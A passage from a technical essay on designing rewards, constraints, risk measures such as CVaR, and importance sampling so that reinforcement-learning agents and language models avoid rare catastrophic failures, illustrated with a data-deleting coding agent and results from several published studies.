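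The multiplier can't account for all of the improvement, because from the second round on, researchers also attacked the model and added the prompts that had worked to its training. A comparison with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 is a better test of the multiplier. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4, which judged the answers, still preferred the model trained with a multiplier that changed during training. A more finely tuned fixed weight might have come closer.

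Dai and colleagues first wrote a constraint requiring every answer to have a cost of 0 or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead. Because safe answers have negative costs, an answer with a cost of −3 can offset a harmful one with a cost of +3.

Later papers modified this approach. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies it to models that also read images, and rescales the reward and cost terms by 1 + λ. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model writes its answer. The paper also describes HC-RLHF, which requires high confidence that the model meets the limit, and another method that constrains the whole distribution of costs.

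Girgis and colleagues added multipliers to GRPO, the algorithm that compares several attempts at each task. Each of their costs is 1 if an attempt breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, so the designer can state each limit as a maximum rate of violations. They normalize the reward and each cost separately before applying the multipliers, and use positive weights that sum to 1, so one constraint can dominate an update without making it very large. *SafeDojo* uses a similar method to train robots inside a learned simulation.

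On a small grid with lava and a battery that could run low, Girgis and colleagues set a 1% limit on each kind of failure. When they normalized the rewards separately, the failure rates rose toward the limits, as the theory predicts. When they combined the rewards before normalizing, the failure rates dropped almost to zero and stayed there. This second result was accidental, because normalization had inflated the weights on the failures, though someone especially worried about the lava might prefer it.

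They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan drives. Its targets were to avoid causing a collision, stay on the drivable area and follow the driving direction, each in 99% of scenes. The table shows results on ordinary scenes. The gate in the second row gives a drive no reward if it breaks any rule.

| Training | Overall score | No at-fault collision | Stayed on drivable area |
|---|---|---|---|
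| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 95.3% | 78.9% |
| Gate | 0.612 | 89.7% | 80.0% |
| Fixed weights, set by hand | 0.623 | 93.2% | 76.5% |
| Multipliers, with GRPO | 0.774 | 95.7% | 92.8% |
| Multipliers, with the older PPO | 0.737 | 98.6% | 89.1% |

Multipliers clearly beat fixed weights here, but neither version reached its 99% target for avoiding collisions or for staying in the drivable area. On harder, synthetic scenes, the GRPO version avoided at-fault collisions only 85.3% of the time. A constraint sets a target for training but doesn't guarantee the result. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), which applies the same method to simulated medical decisions, also warns that it gives no hard guarantee, so it reports the measured safety levels. It also blocks inadmissible actions before the agent chooses, which is a stronger protection where the designer can list those actions in advance.

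Constraints also helped with grade-school mathematics. When Girgis and colleagues rewarded short answers and made correctness a constraint, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 88.7% of the problems, compared with 76.8% with GDPO, but its answers were about twice as long as with GDPO.

### A budget for something that hardly ever happens

All of these models broke their rules often enough for the training program to measure the violation rate. The deletion agent fails so rarely that its measured rate is mostly noise.

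Suppose each batch contains 1,000 tasks, and the limit is still 1 in 100,000. With a step size of 1, λ would need more than five million batches to reach 505, even if the agent worked fast the whole time. The designer therefore chooses a step size of 1,000,000. Now λ falls by 10 after every batch without a deletion and rises by 990 after a batch with one deletion.

If λ starts just below 505, the agent works fast and λ falls until a deletion happens, typically after about ten batches. The deletion raises λ to about 1,400, and the agent becomes careful. Over the next 90 batches or so, λ drifts back down to 505 and the agent starts to work fast again. If the policy responds this quickly, each spell of fast work ends only when the agent has deleted something. The long-run average is about one deletion in 100,000 tasks, as the designer asked, but whether the finished agent is fast or careful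 depends on when training stops.

A step size a hundred times smaller makes λ steadier, but the agent then works fast for about the first 560 batches, and deletes data about 56 times, before λ reaches 505. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns generally that a policy may break its constraints while the multiplier is still adapting. Slowing λ also goes against Szepesvári's advice that λ should move faster than the policy.

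*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an alternative from 2017, Constrained Policy Optimization, which checks every update before accepting it. The method estimates how a small change to the policy would affect the cost, then looks for the best change that stays within the limit and isn't too large. But it makes that estimate from the same batches, so if a batch contains no deletions, all changes look equally safe.

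Even checking a finished agent takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that it deletes data less than once in 100,000 tasks, a tester needs about 300,000 tasks without a single deletion. An agent that passes is still allowed ten deletions in every million tasks. Destroying ten companies' records uses up the same budget as destroying ten test files, and all ten deletions could happen to the same customer.

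A designer can reduce the noise by limiting a more frequent behavior that causes the deletions. If the fast policy is dangerous because it skips a check, limiting unchecked tasks to one in eleven has the same effect as the limit on deletions, and a batch of 1,000 tasks is enough to measure the rate of unchecked tasks fairly well. This works only if the designer knows which behavior causes the deletions and how often it does so.

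### Putting safety strictly first

Some designers don't want to trade safety for work at any rate, even one found during training. They can use a lexicographic order, in which work only breaks ties on safety. Giving safety a much larger weight than work can approximate this order, but in general no Markovian reward can express it exactly.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses this approach for agents that people must be able to correct and switch off. The agent receives five scores: for deferring to a human, keeping its off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. They have decreasing weights α₁ to α₅, which must also satisfy

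α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B ÷ |c|) × α₅

where B is the largest possible size of the task score and c is the negative impact score of an irreversible action. If B is 1 and c is −0.1, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are enough. Nayebi proves that in a one-step game, an agent with such weights always waits for approval, never lies and avoids irreversible actions.

This is still a weighted sum, so the learner can still neglect rare failures. The impact score depends on how much an action changes what the agent expects to remain possible. If a command has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the data, and the score tracks only whether the data survives, c is −0.0001 and α₄ has to be more than 20,000 times α₅. The designer again needs some idea of how rare the failure is.

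The proof also allows for errors in the learned scores and in the agent's planning. It shows that the probability of a failure is at most a constant times the combined error, and with the weights above, the constant is about 11. Guaranteeing a failure probability below one in a million would therefore require a combined error below about one in 11 million, far less than anyone can expect from a learned score. Nayebi accepts that learning accurate scores is the main remaining problem.

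The extension to many steps is weaker still. It requires each safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights (with the task weight multiplied by B), where γ is the discount factor. One of those margins is at most α₄, the smallest of the four safety weights, so it is less than a quarter of the sum. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9. Since γ is usually 0.9 or more, the theorem doesn't cover most agents that plan ahead.

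A strict order has another practical drawback. Two policies almost never have exactly the same estimated safety, so speed would almost never count. A threshold T solves this by ranking policies first on

the smaller of (safety score, T)

and then on task reward. All policies that are safe enough now tie, and the agent can choose the fastest of them.

But agents with a threshold sometimes stop making progress because every useful action seems too risky. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley found this in experiments on avoiding side effects. In one task, the agent carried bottles that it might drop and break. While it was still exploring, its own random moves made finishing the job look dangerous.

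A constraint could make the deletion agent stop working permanently after a single accident. Suppose the agent may only use a policy whose estimated deletion rate is at most 1 in 100,000. If the careful policy happens to delete something within its first 50,000 tasks, its estimated rate at that point is at least 1 in 50,000, so the agent has to stop. It then collects no more data that could lower the estimate, which is the hot-stove effect.

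### Gates and curves

A gate like the one in the driving experiment takes away only one task's reward, as GDPO's conditioned rewards do, so it is not necessarily stricter than a penalty. Under a gate, the deletion agent's fast policy would average a reward of 0.9999 and its careful policy about 0.95, so the agent would choose the fast one.

Gates can also make learning harder. In the driving experiment, the gate led to a lower overall score and more collisions than no reinforcement learning. Girgis and colleagues explain that breaking any rule removes the whole reward signal. If every attempt at a scene breaks some rule, they all score zero, and the model can't learn that one was nearly right.

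Curved functions change the exchange rate gradually. The strictest version counts only the agent's lowest score, but Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, point out that this becomes inflexible with dozens of objectives. Almost any action makes at least one of them slightly worse, so doing nothing would usually win. They propose a softer rule that transforms each score x and adds up the results. Their most successful function is

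f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

The function gives each additional gain less weight, while the penalty for a loss grows exponentially with its size. A loss of 1 becomes −1.7 and a loss of 3 becomes −19. Offsetting the larger loss would take a gain of about 194 million on another objective. In four small grid worlds, Smith and colleagues found that agents learned faster with this function than with the threshold rule. Unlike a threshold, the function always gives the agent some incentive to pursue the task.

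However, the function's effect depends heavily on the units. If the designer measures safety in units a hundred times larger, the loss of 3 becomes a loss of 0.03, and the function barely changes it. The designer therefore has to choose a scale instead of a weight, and that choice matters just as much.

For rare failures, it also matters when the program applies the curve. Smith and colleagues applied it to the agent's estimates of its expected scores. Suppose a deletion lowers the safety score by 10. Here is how the deletion agent would fare if the program applied the curve to the averages, and if it applied the curve to each task's outcome before averaging:

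| Policy | Curve applied to averages | Curve applied to each outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.69 | −1.51 |
| Careful | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The fast policy loses only 0.001 points of safety on average, which is too small for the curve to affect. Applying the same curve to the outcome turns a deletion into a loss of about 22,000, so the careful policy scores much higher. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, add that the program should add up the rewards from each step before applying a curve, because many small losses can amount to a large one.

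In language model training, the choice of function for combining objectives has so far made little difference. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, scored answers separately on principles such as factuality and toxicity, then combined the scores in seven ways, including a weighted sum, the lowest score and a soft minimum. All seven beat training with a single preference model, but the differences between them were indistinguishable from noise. The comparison used GPT-2-medium, a very small model, and ordinary conversations in which no answer was thousands of times worse than the rest.

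### How laboratories combine safety and helpfulness

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) used one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness. If the prompt might provoke an unsafe answer, or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15, the reward was based only on the safety score. Otherwise, it was based only on the helpfulness score.

This resembles a threshold rule, and its effectiveness depends on the accuracy of the safety score. At a threshold of 0.15, 89% of the answers that the safety model flagged in Meta's test were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of the unsafe answers. An unsafe answer it missed could earn the full reward for helpfulness unless Meta had tagged the prompt as risky.

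OpenAI described a different rule in 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, score each answer from 0 to 1 on both safety and helpfulness and multiply the two:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A severe violation has a safety score of 0 and earns nothing, while a borderline one loses part of its reward. The model can also earn a high helpfulness score by explaining why it won't answer and suggesting something safer. OpenAI used this method in GPT-5. To test it, the researchers trained two otherwise matched models, one with this method and one to refuse unsafe requests, and compared them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. The new method improved safety on requests that could serve either good or bad purposes, and safety was about the same on openly malicious ones. It also made the remaining violations less severe and the model more helpful.

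The product is a softer kind of gate and has the same weakness, since the worst possible answer earns 0, the same as a useless one. Suppose a full answer would score 1 if safe, and a cautious alternative would score 0.6. The full answer then earns more on average as long as the chance of a severe violation is below 40%. If a violation did a hundred times as much harm as a good answer does good, that chance would have to be below about 0.4% for the full answer to be the better choice.

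OpenAI designed this rule for answers. For coding agents, it has published the data-loss test described at the start and the reward for preserving a user's edits. The combined score in the data-loss test works as a gate, so if it were used as a training reward, it would penalize deleting a database no more than leaving the job unfinished.

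## Can the learner be made to care about the worst outcomes instead of the average?

A limit on the average penalty still lets good cases offset bad ones. An owner who objects to that can keep the same penalty but train the learner to maximize the average of the worst outcomes instead of the average of all outcomes.

### Averaging only the worst cases

The most common measure of this kind is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is popular in finance. The designer picks a fraction α, and CVaR is the average outcome in the worst fraction α of cases. At α = 100% it equals the ordinary average, and as α shrinks toward zero it approaches the worst outcome.

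When many outcomes tie, as they do for the deletion agent, the worst 5% has no clear edge. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give a formula that also covers this case:

CVaR = the largest value, over all thresholds ν, of ν − (average shortfall below ν) ÷ α

The shortfall is how far an outcome falls below ν, and it is zero for outcomes above ν. For the fast policy, the best threshold is 1, the reward for an ordinary task. With a penalty of 100, a deletion falls 100 short of that once in 10,000 tasks, so at α = 5%

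CVaR of the fast policy = 1 − (0.0001 × 100) ÷ 0.05 = 0.80

The careful policy gets 0.948, so it now ranks first, although a penalty of 100 favored the fast policy on average.

Of the worst 500 tasks in 10,000, only one contains a deletion, and the other 499 are ordinary tasks that earned 1. The deletion's share rises from 0.01% to 0.2%, which has the same effect as multiplying the penalty by 20. That is enough when the penalty is 100, but it would hardly help the CARLA driving reward, whose crash penalty was too small by a factor of about a million.

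A smaller α gives the deletion more weight. The table uses a penalty of 100 throughout.

| α | Deletions' share of the fast policy's tail | CVaR, fast | CVaR, careful | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the average) | 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 505 |
| 5% | 0.2% | 0.80 | 0.948 | 25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | −9 | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | −99 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100% | −99 | −99.05 | none |

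Deletions fill the fast policy's tail only when α falls to 1 in 10,000. At 1 in a million, they fill the careful policy's tail too, and the fast policy again scores higher because its other rewards are 0.05 higher. An objective based only on the worst case doesn't distinguish a policy that often causes a disaster from one that hardly ever does.

A small α also leaves the learner with little data to learn from. If α is 1 in 10,000, the learner keeps only one of every 10,000 tasks it runs.

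### Training on the tail

The standard training method, which dates from 2015, works in batches. The program runs N attempts, finds the return that separates the worst αN from the rest, and throws the rest away. Each attempt it keeps then changes the policy in proportion to

return of the attempt − cutoff return

This difference is never positive, so an attempt can only make its own actions less likely.

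*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a maze in which an agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses 1 point per step, up to 32. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard demands a payment averaging 32 points. The short path has the higher average return, but the long path has the better CVaR at α = 5%, which is the average return over the worst 5% of episodes.

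The standard method never learned the long path. At some points in training, the agent took it in up to half of its episodes, but those episodes went well, so none was among the worst 5% that the program kept. In most batches, the agent had wandered until the points ran out in all of the worst episodes, scoring −32 in each. Their returns equaled the cutoff, so the update was zero.

Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success. They proved that if a share β of the policy's attempts tie for the worst return, and β is larger than α, then

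probability of escaping within n updates ≤ n × e^(−2N(β − α)²)

If each batch has 400 attempts, α is 5% and a quarter of attempts are tied, the chance of escaping within a million updates is below 1 in 10 million.

The remedy has two parts. Training starts with α at 100% and lowers it steadily to the target over the first 80% of the updates, so the agent sees its successes early on. A separate program learns which conditions lead to bad outcomes and samples them more often, for example by posting more guards who demand larger payments, and uses weights to correct for the oversampling. The agent learned the long path only when both parts were used. With only the gradual α, it learned the short path, and with only the harder sampling, it still overlooked its successes.

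The combined method also did well in two other simulations. In one, a car had to follow an erratic driver who had a 0.2% chance of braking hard at each of 20 moments. At α = 1%, the combined method lowered the CVaR cost by 28% and avoided the rare accidents that happened to an agent trained on the average. The standard CVaR method did worse than ordinary training even on CVaR. In the other simulation, agents allocated servers to user requests. The standard method kept eight servers running at all times, while the combined method kept five and added more when demand jumped.

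Hard braking occurs in about 4% of those drives, making it roughly 400 times as common as the fast policy's deletions. The method also requires a designer who can control the training conditions and knows which ones to vary.

*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) uses statistical extrapolation for rarer losses, fitting a curve to all losses above a moderate threshold to estimate the average loss much further into the tail. It builds on *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024), whose method needed a separate evaluation for each of the policy's parameters, which made it impractical for neural networks. In a simulated financial hedging task, policies trained on the extrapolated tail behaved much like ordinary CVaR policies in normal markets and lost less in extreme ones.

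This works if disasters are larger versions of common losses, as they often are in markets. Suppose 5% of the deletion agent's tasks lose more than 0.2 points to delays, by 0.1 on average, and that larger delays become exponentially rarer. The estimated average loss in the worst 1 in 10,000 tasks is then

0.2 + 0.1 × (1 + ln 500) ≈ 0.92

A deletion that costs 10,000 isn't on that curve, and no number of delays would reveal it.

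### Language models trained on their worst answers

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha et al., 2025) adapts the gradual schedule to RLHF. The model completes a batch of prompts and trains on the whole batch at first, then on a shrinking share with the lowest scores. GPT-2 and GPT-J, both already old, had to finish movie reviews on a positive note or finish toxic comments without further toxicity. The table gives average scores on the worst prompts, where higher is better.

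| Task and model | Before | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, GPT-2 | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Movie reviews, GPT-J | −2.67 | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Wikipedia comments, GPT-2 | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The gains on toxicity are large compared with the variation between training runs. The gain on reviews is less certain, because GPT-2's scores varied widely across three runs and GPT-J had only one. Risk-averse training also made GPT-2 slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive reviews. The tests that varied α used values from 0.2 to 0.4, so the "worst" cases made up at least a fifth of the batch. Because the program ranks answers to different prompts together, these cases are largely answers to the nastiest prompts, and the method works much like extra training on hard examples.

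Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, put the tail into a constraint instead. Imagine sorting the answers of the original model and the new one from least to most harmful, then comparing them rank by rank. If the new model's cost is no higher at any rank, its costs are better in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance. Their method, called RAD, measures

improvement = average over all ranks of (old cost − new cost, or 0 if that is negative)

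and uses a Lagrange multiplier to keep this figure above a minimum, which they set at 10. The designer can also give ranks near the harmful end more weight. Counting only the ranks beyond a cutoff gives a CVaR version.

The formula counts ranks that get worse as zero, so a model that lowers the cost of 95% of its answers by 11 points scores 10.45 and passes, however harmful the other 5% become. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the weighted risk falls by the full minimum if no rank gets worse, and report that any worsening typically shrinks toward zero by the end of training.

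They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with each of seven weightings and compared the results with Safe RLHF. They used the cost model from training to classify answers as safe or unsafe. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, they used GPT-4o-mini to judge which of two answers was less harmful.

| Weighting | Safe answers | HarmBench, beats Safe RLHF | HarmBench, loses |
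|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| All ranks equal | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| One rank near the harmful end | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| CVaR | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Linear | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| Power | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Wang | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |

Weighting the whole distribution equally did no better than Safe RLHF, but most versions that emphasize the harmful end did somewhat better. The CVaR version had a lower tail cost than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, and its answers were less helpful. The exponential and power versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

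All of these methods fix the degree of caution during training. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one model that takes α as an input, so that after training, a hospital could choose more caution than a novelist. A small added network adjusts some of the model's parameters according to α. The main experiments used a 70-million-parameter model, trained at α values from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested at values in between.

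On a safety task, the adjustable model's CVaR at α = 0.2 (its average score over the worst 20% of outcomes) was 8.54, close to the 8.58 of a model trained only for that level. An untrained model with α stated in its prompt scored 0.98, and a model trained at α = 0.9 scored 5.57. The model trained at 0.1 also beat the one trained at 0.9 when both were measured at α = 0.8, by 9.14 to 8.74, so training for the worst outcomes didn't lower the score at that level on this task. On movie reviews, the model trained at 0.9 did better at 0.8.

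Even the strictest setting multiplies the weight of a rare failure by only ten. A designer who could not decide how heavily to penalize a deletion must now choose the fraction α instead, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no generally accepted way to choose it.

### What else is in the tail

CVaR is an ordinary average within the tail, so it weighs common failures against disasters there just as the plain average does. Suppose the fast agent also leaves 5% of its tasks unfinished and receives a reward of 0 for them, while a deletion carries a penalty of 100. Eliminating deletions would raise its CVaR at α = 5% by 0.198, and so would cutting unfinished tasks from 5% to 4%. Each change would raise the plain average by 0.01. CVaR gives deletions more weight relative to ordinary successes, but not relative to other failures in the tail. If the deletion penalty is too low compared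 with those failures, only a higher penalty or a much smaller α will fix it. In Greenberg and colleagues' maze, common failures filled so much of the tail that the guard hardly appeared in it.

This approach also depends on accurate scores to identify the worst outcomes. If a monitor misses a deletion, the task looks like an ordinary success and the program discards it. False alarms add harmless tasks to the tail. With one false alarm in 1,000 tasks and α at 1 in 1,000, both policies' tails consist entirely of penalized tasks, and the fast policy scores 0.05 higher whatever the penalty is. In the language model experiments, the scores came from learned models, which Liu and colleagues call imperfect proxies for human judgment. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on pairwise comparisons, which can't record that one answer is thousands of times worse than another.

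### Plans that change halfway

An agent that makes several decisions in a row can also reverse its preferences about risk along the way. Gagne and Dayan give an example with α at 10%. The agent can accept a certain loss of 4 or carry on. If it carries on, it earns 2 nine times in ten, and otherwise it faces a second choice, between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays 1 nine times in ten and loses 2 otherwise.

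At the start, the worst tenth of cases are exactly those in which the agent gets into trouble. In those cases the gamble averages 0.7 and the safe choice gives 0, so the agent plans to gamble. Once it is in trouble, it considers the worst tenth of the outcomes that are still possible. For the gamble that is a loss of 2, so the agent switches to the safe choice. An agent that maximizes the average never reverses its plan in this way.

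*Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) describes this way of reapplying the measure at each stage as common among practitioners, and notes that critics see the resulting reversals as a sign of irrationality. Gagne and Dayan compare the two standard fixes in a grid world with a reward of 3 for reaching the goal, a penalty of 2 for taking an exit and a penalty of 15 for falling into a lava pit.

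The first repair holds the agent to its original plan by adjusting α along the way. In the example, α rises from 10% to 100% when the agent gets into trouble, because it is already in the worst tenth of outcomes. In the grid world, this agent keeps heading for the goal even after slipping to the edge of the lava, whereas an agent that started there with the original α would head for the exit. Bad luck therefore makes the agent less cautious, and a coding agent halfway through a botched migration might likewise press on when its owner would most like it to stop.

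The second repair applies CVaR at each stage to the CVaR of the next. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) gives the formal definitions. The agent no longer contradicts itself, but its caution compounds from stage to stage. When Gagne and Dayan added a remote chance of losing 5 to the example, the agent preferred the certain loss of 4. The larger loss requires four unlikely steps and has only a 1 in 10,000 chance from the start, but each stage multiplies its weight by ten. This could suit an owner who worries about long chains of errors, but in the grid world, the agent gave up at the start.

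Consistency alone is a weak test of a cautious policy. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) shows that one can construct risk measures that make any given policy consistent, as long as no other policy is uniformly better.

### The case for averaging

One objection to CVaR is that it only changes how heavily failures are penalized. With a penalty of 500 and α at 5%, the fast policy has a CVaR of 0 and the careful one 0.94. An ordinary average with a penalty of 10,000 gives exactly the same scores, so an owner who prefers the CVaR result could set the penalty for a deletion at 10,000 and keep using the average.

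The equivalence holds more widely. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) uses a mixture of the average cost and CVaR, and shows that once the threshold ν is fixed, the problem becomes an ordinary average with a re-priced cost. If the mixture is half and half and the tail is 5%, each unit of loss beyond the threshold counts 0.5 + 0.5 × 20 = 10.5 times, and each unit below it counts half. The designer then only has to search for the right threshold. (The re-pricing applies to the total for a whole task, so it doesn't conflict with the proof that no Markovian reward can express risk aversion.)

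The average is also what a large operator experiences. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that when people query models billions of times a day, even rare worst-case behavior will occur. An operator that runs the fast policy on a million tasks a year should expect about 100 deletions a year, and an average of only about 120 in its worst 5% of years. A firm with 1,000 tasks a year should expect 0.1 deletions a year, but an average of about 1.1 in its worst 5% of years. CVaR at 5% therefore multiplies the weight of deletions by about 1.2 for the operator and 11 for the firm when outcomes are measured per year, but by 20 for both when they are measured per task. Anyone who uses CVaR has to decide what counts as one outcome, and that choice can matter as much as α.

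This defense is convincing for an operator that can absorb its losses and has set the right penalties for them, including for its customers' losses. For the small firm, the right penalty for a deletion depends on whether the firm would survive it, and CVaR is a rough substitute for working that out.

### When failure ends the game

An agent can also become cautious without any special objective if failure means losing all future reward. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studied agents that maximize ordinary expected return but stop permanently when their balance reaches zero. In one setting, the safe action adds 1 to the balance. The risky action adds 24 with a probability of 65% and subtracts 30 otherwise, for an average gain of 5.1. The best policy takes the risky action when the balance is large, but takes the safe action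 in the 30 positions nearest zero, where a single loss could bring the balance to zero.

The same reasoning makes an agent reckless when it is bound to fail anyway. In another setting, the safe action always subtracts 16, while the risky one adds 30 with a probability of 40% and subtracts 50 otherwise. The risky action is worse on average, but when the total is near zero, the best policy is to take it, because only a win can delay failure. This happened in all 69 declining settings that Chen tested.

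A simple learning program found much the same policies by trial and error. It played 500,000 practice games, starting from random positions and acting at random half the time, so it had many chances to reach ruin. The model has only one quantity, two actions and one way to fail.

If a deletion stops the deletion agent for good, the agent loses all its future reward, which works like a penalty of that size. With no other penalty, the careful policy would have the higher expected return only if the lost reward exceeded the break-even figure of 505 tasks' worth, which requires a discount factor above about 0.998. At a more usual 0.99, the agent would lose fewer than 100 tasks' worth and would stay fast. If training treats each task as a separate game, as it commonly does for language models, a deletion at the end of a task forfeits nothing.

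## Can training and testing reach failures too rare to meet by chance?

A learner that never encounters a deletion can't learn from the penalty for it, however large. But a designer who controls the training environment can make failures happen more often and then correct for their increased frequency, which statisticians call importance sampling.

### Causing failures on purpose

Suppose every deletion starts with a trap, such as a folder that looks temporary but holds the only copy of the data. One real task in 10,000 contains a trap. The fast policy deletes the data in every trap, and the careful policy avoids 99 traps in 100, so their deletion rates are still 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000.

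In a simulator, the designer can put a trap in one task in ten. To keep the averages right, the training program multiplies each outcome by a weight:

weight = real probability ÷ probability in training

For a task with a trap, the weight is 0.0001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.001. For any other task, it is 0.9999 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11. With a penalty of 10,000, the fast policy's weighted average is

0.1 × 0.001 × (1 − 10,000) + 0.9 × 1.11 × 1 ≈ 0

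which is its true score. The weights preserve the average, but the estimate is much less noisy. In 1,000 practice tasks, the fast policy now deletes data about 100 times, and the typical error in its estimated score falls from about 3.2 to 0.1. Of the thousand learners described earlier, 905 wrongly preferred the fast policy. With importance sampling, practically all of them would choose the careful one.

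A larger penalty can't replace this, because it multiplies the noise along with the average loss. According to *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016), the variance of the total reward grows with the probability of an accident times the square of its penalty. With a penalty of 10,000, that is 10,000 for the fast policy, and importance sampling reduces it to about 11. (The paper's own solution is to put hard safety constraints in a part of the policy that doesn't learn.)

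If the designer leaves out the weights, the agent trains in a world with a thousand times as many traps. This has the same effect as raising the penalty from 10,000 to 10 million. The fast policy then scores −999 and the careful one −9.05, so the agent does best by staying idle. Leaving out the weights may help if the original penalty was too low, but it also changes the effective penalty for a deletion, perhaps without the designer noticing.

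Group normalization can make the method fail with or without the weights. All attempts at a task face the same trap, so if half of them are fast, the fast ones get an advantage of about −1 when there is a trap and +1 when there isn't. With traps in one task in ten and no weights, the fast attempts still have an average advantage of +0.8. Traps would have to appear in more than half of all tasks before training favored the careful policy. Applying the weights after normalization makes this worse, because they shrink the traps' influence back to its original tiny size.

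The designer also has to know how often traps really occur. If they occur in one task in 1,000 but the weight is based on one in 10,000, the estimated harm from deletions will be ten times too small.

### From broken links to failing servers

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, studied events that strike regardless of what the agent does, such as a broken network link or a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. They assumed that the designer knows how often the event really occurs and can change that probability in a simulator, but nothing else about it. Their algorithm estimates how well a fixed policy will do:

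1. Start with the rare event happening half the time.
2. Simulate a step, weight the result, and update the estimated value of the current state.
3. Keep track of how much of that value comes from rare events (T) and how much from normal ones (U).
4. Set the probability of the rare event to |T| ÷ (|T| + |U|), within bounds that keep both kinds of event in the data, and repeat from step 2.

For the fast policy with a penalty of 10,000, T is about −1 and U about 1, so the simulator would put a trap in half of the tasks. With a penalty of 100, it would put a trap in about 1% of tasks. The algorithm therefore gives the learner more practice with failures that contribute more to the score. Frank and colleagues proved that its estimates converge to the correct values.

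The method in *OFFER* learns which rare conditions to sample while it trains the policy, so it improves the policy as well as evaluating it. It favors the conditions that most reduce the noise in the gradient, and is guaranteed to reach a policy that no small change would improve.

*FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) adapts the 2008 algorithm to search for the best policy in mobile networks that run users' programs on small servers nearby. These networks handle jobs that can't wait for a distant data center, such as spotting obstacles for a car. The operator moves each user's program from server to server as the user moves. It can also keep a backup on another server, which uses resources at every step but helps only when a server fails.

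Siew and colleagues' agent estimates the value of each action in each state and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It trains in a simulator that adjusts the failure rate as in the 2008 algorithm, then runs where servers fail at their natural rate. They proved that the basic version converges to the best policy for the real failure rate.

In the tests, a server failed in one step out of 100. The penalty for a failure without a usable backup was 4,000 with three locations and 15,000 with nine, while the penalties for ordinary delays were between 2 and 10. In one state of the nine-location version, the agent valued an action at about −15 if it put the backup on a different server and −75 if it made no backup. A backup on the same server as the program was worth −81, since it costs money and fails along with the program.

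Agents trained at the natural failure rate had higher average costs than agents trained with importance sampling, and much higher costs during failures. With nine locations, the agent trained with importance sampling had higher costs when nothing failed, because its backups added to the total.

These results probably overstate the benefit of importance sampling. A failure rate of one in 100 is a hundred times the fast policy's deletion rate, so an ordinary learner should have had plenty of failures to learn from. Siew and colleagues write that the agents they compared against learned only a uniform or random policy, which suggests those agents were poorly trained in general. The researchers did not test failures as rare as one in 10,000, where ordinary learning has much more trouble.

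### Traffic that tests a car

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, used a related idea to test self-driving cars. They trained the simulated vehicles around the car to create situations in which it might crash. The car doesn't learn from the test, so the method makes testing faster but doesn't make the car safer.

The surrounding vehicles have the same problem as the deletion agent, because almost all of their experience is uneventful. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, the training therefore removes long stretches in which everyone drives as expected and keeps dangerous moments, such as another driver running a red light.

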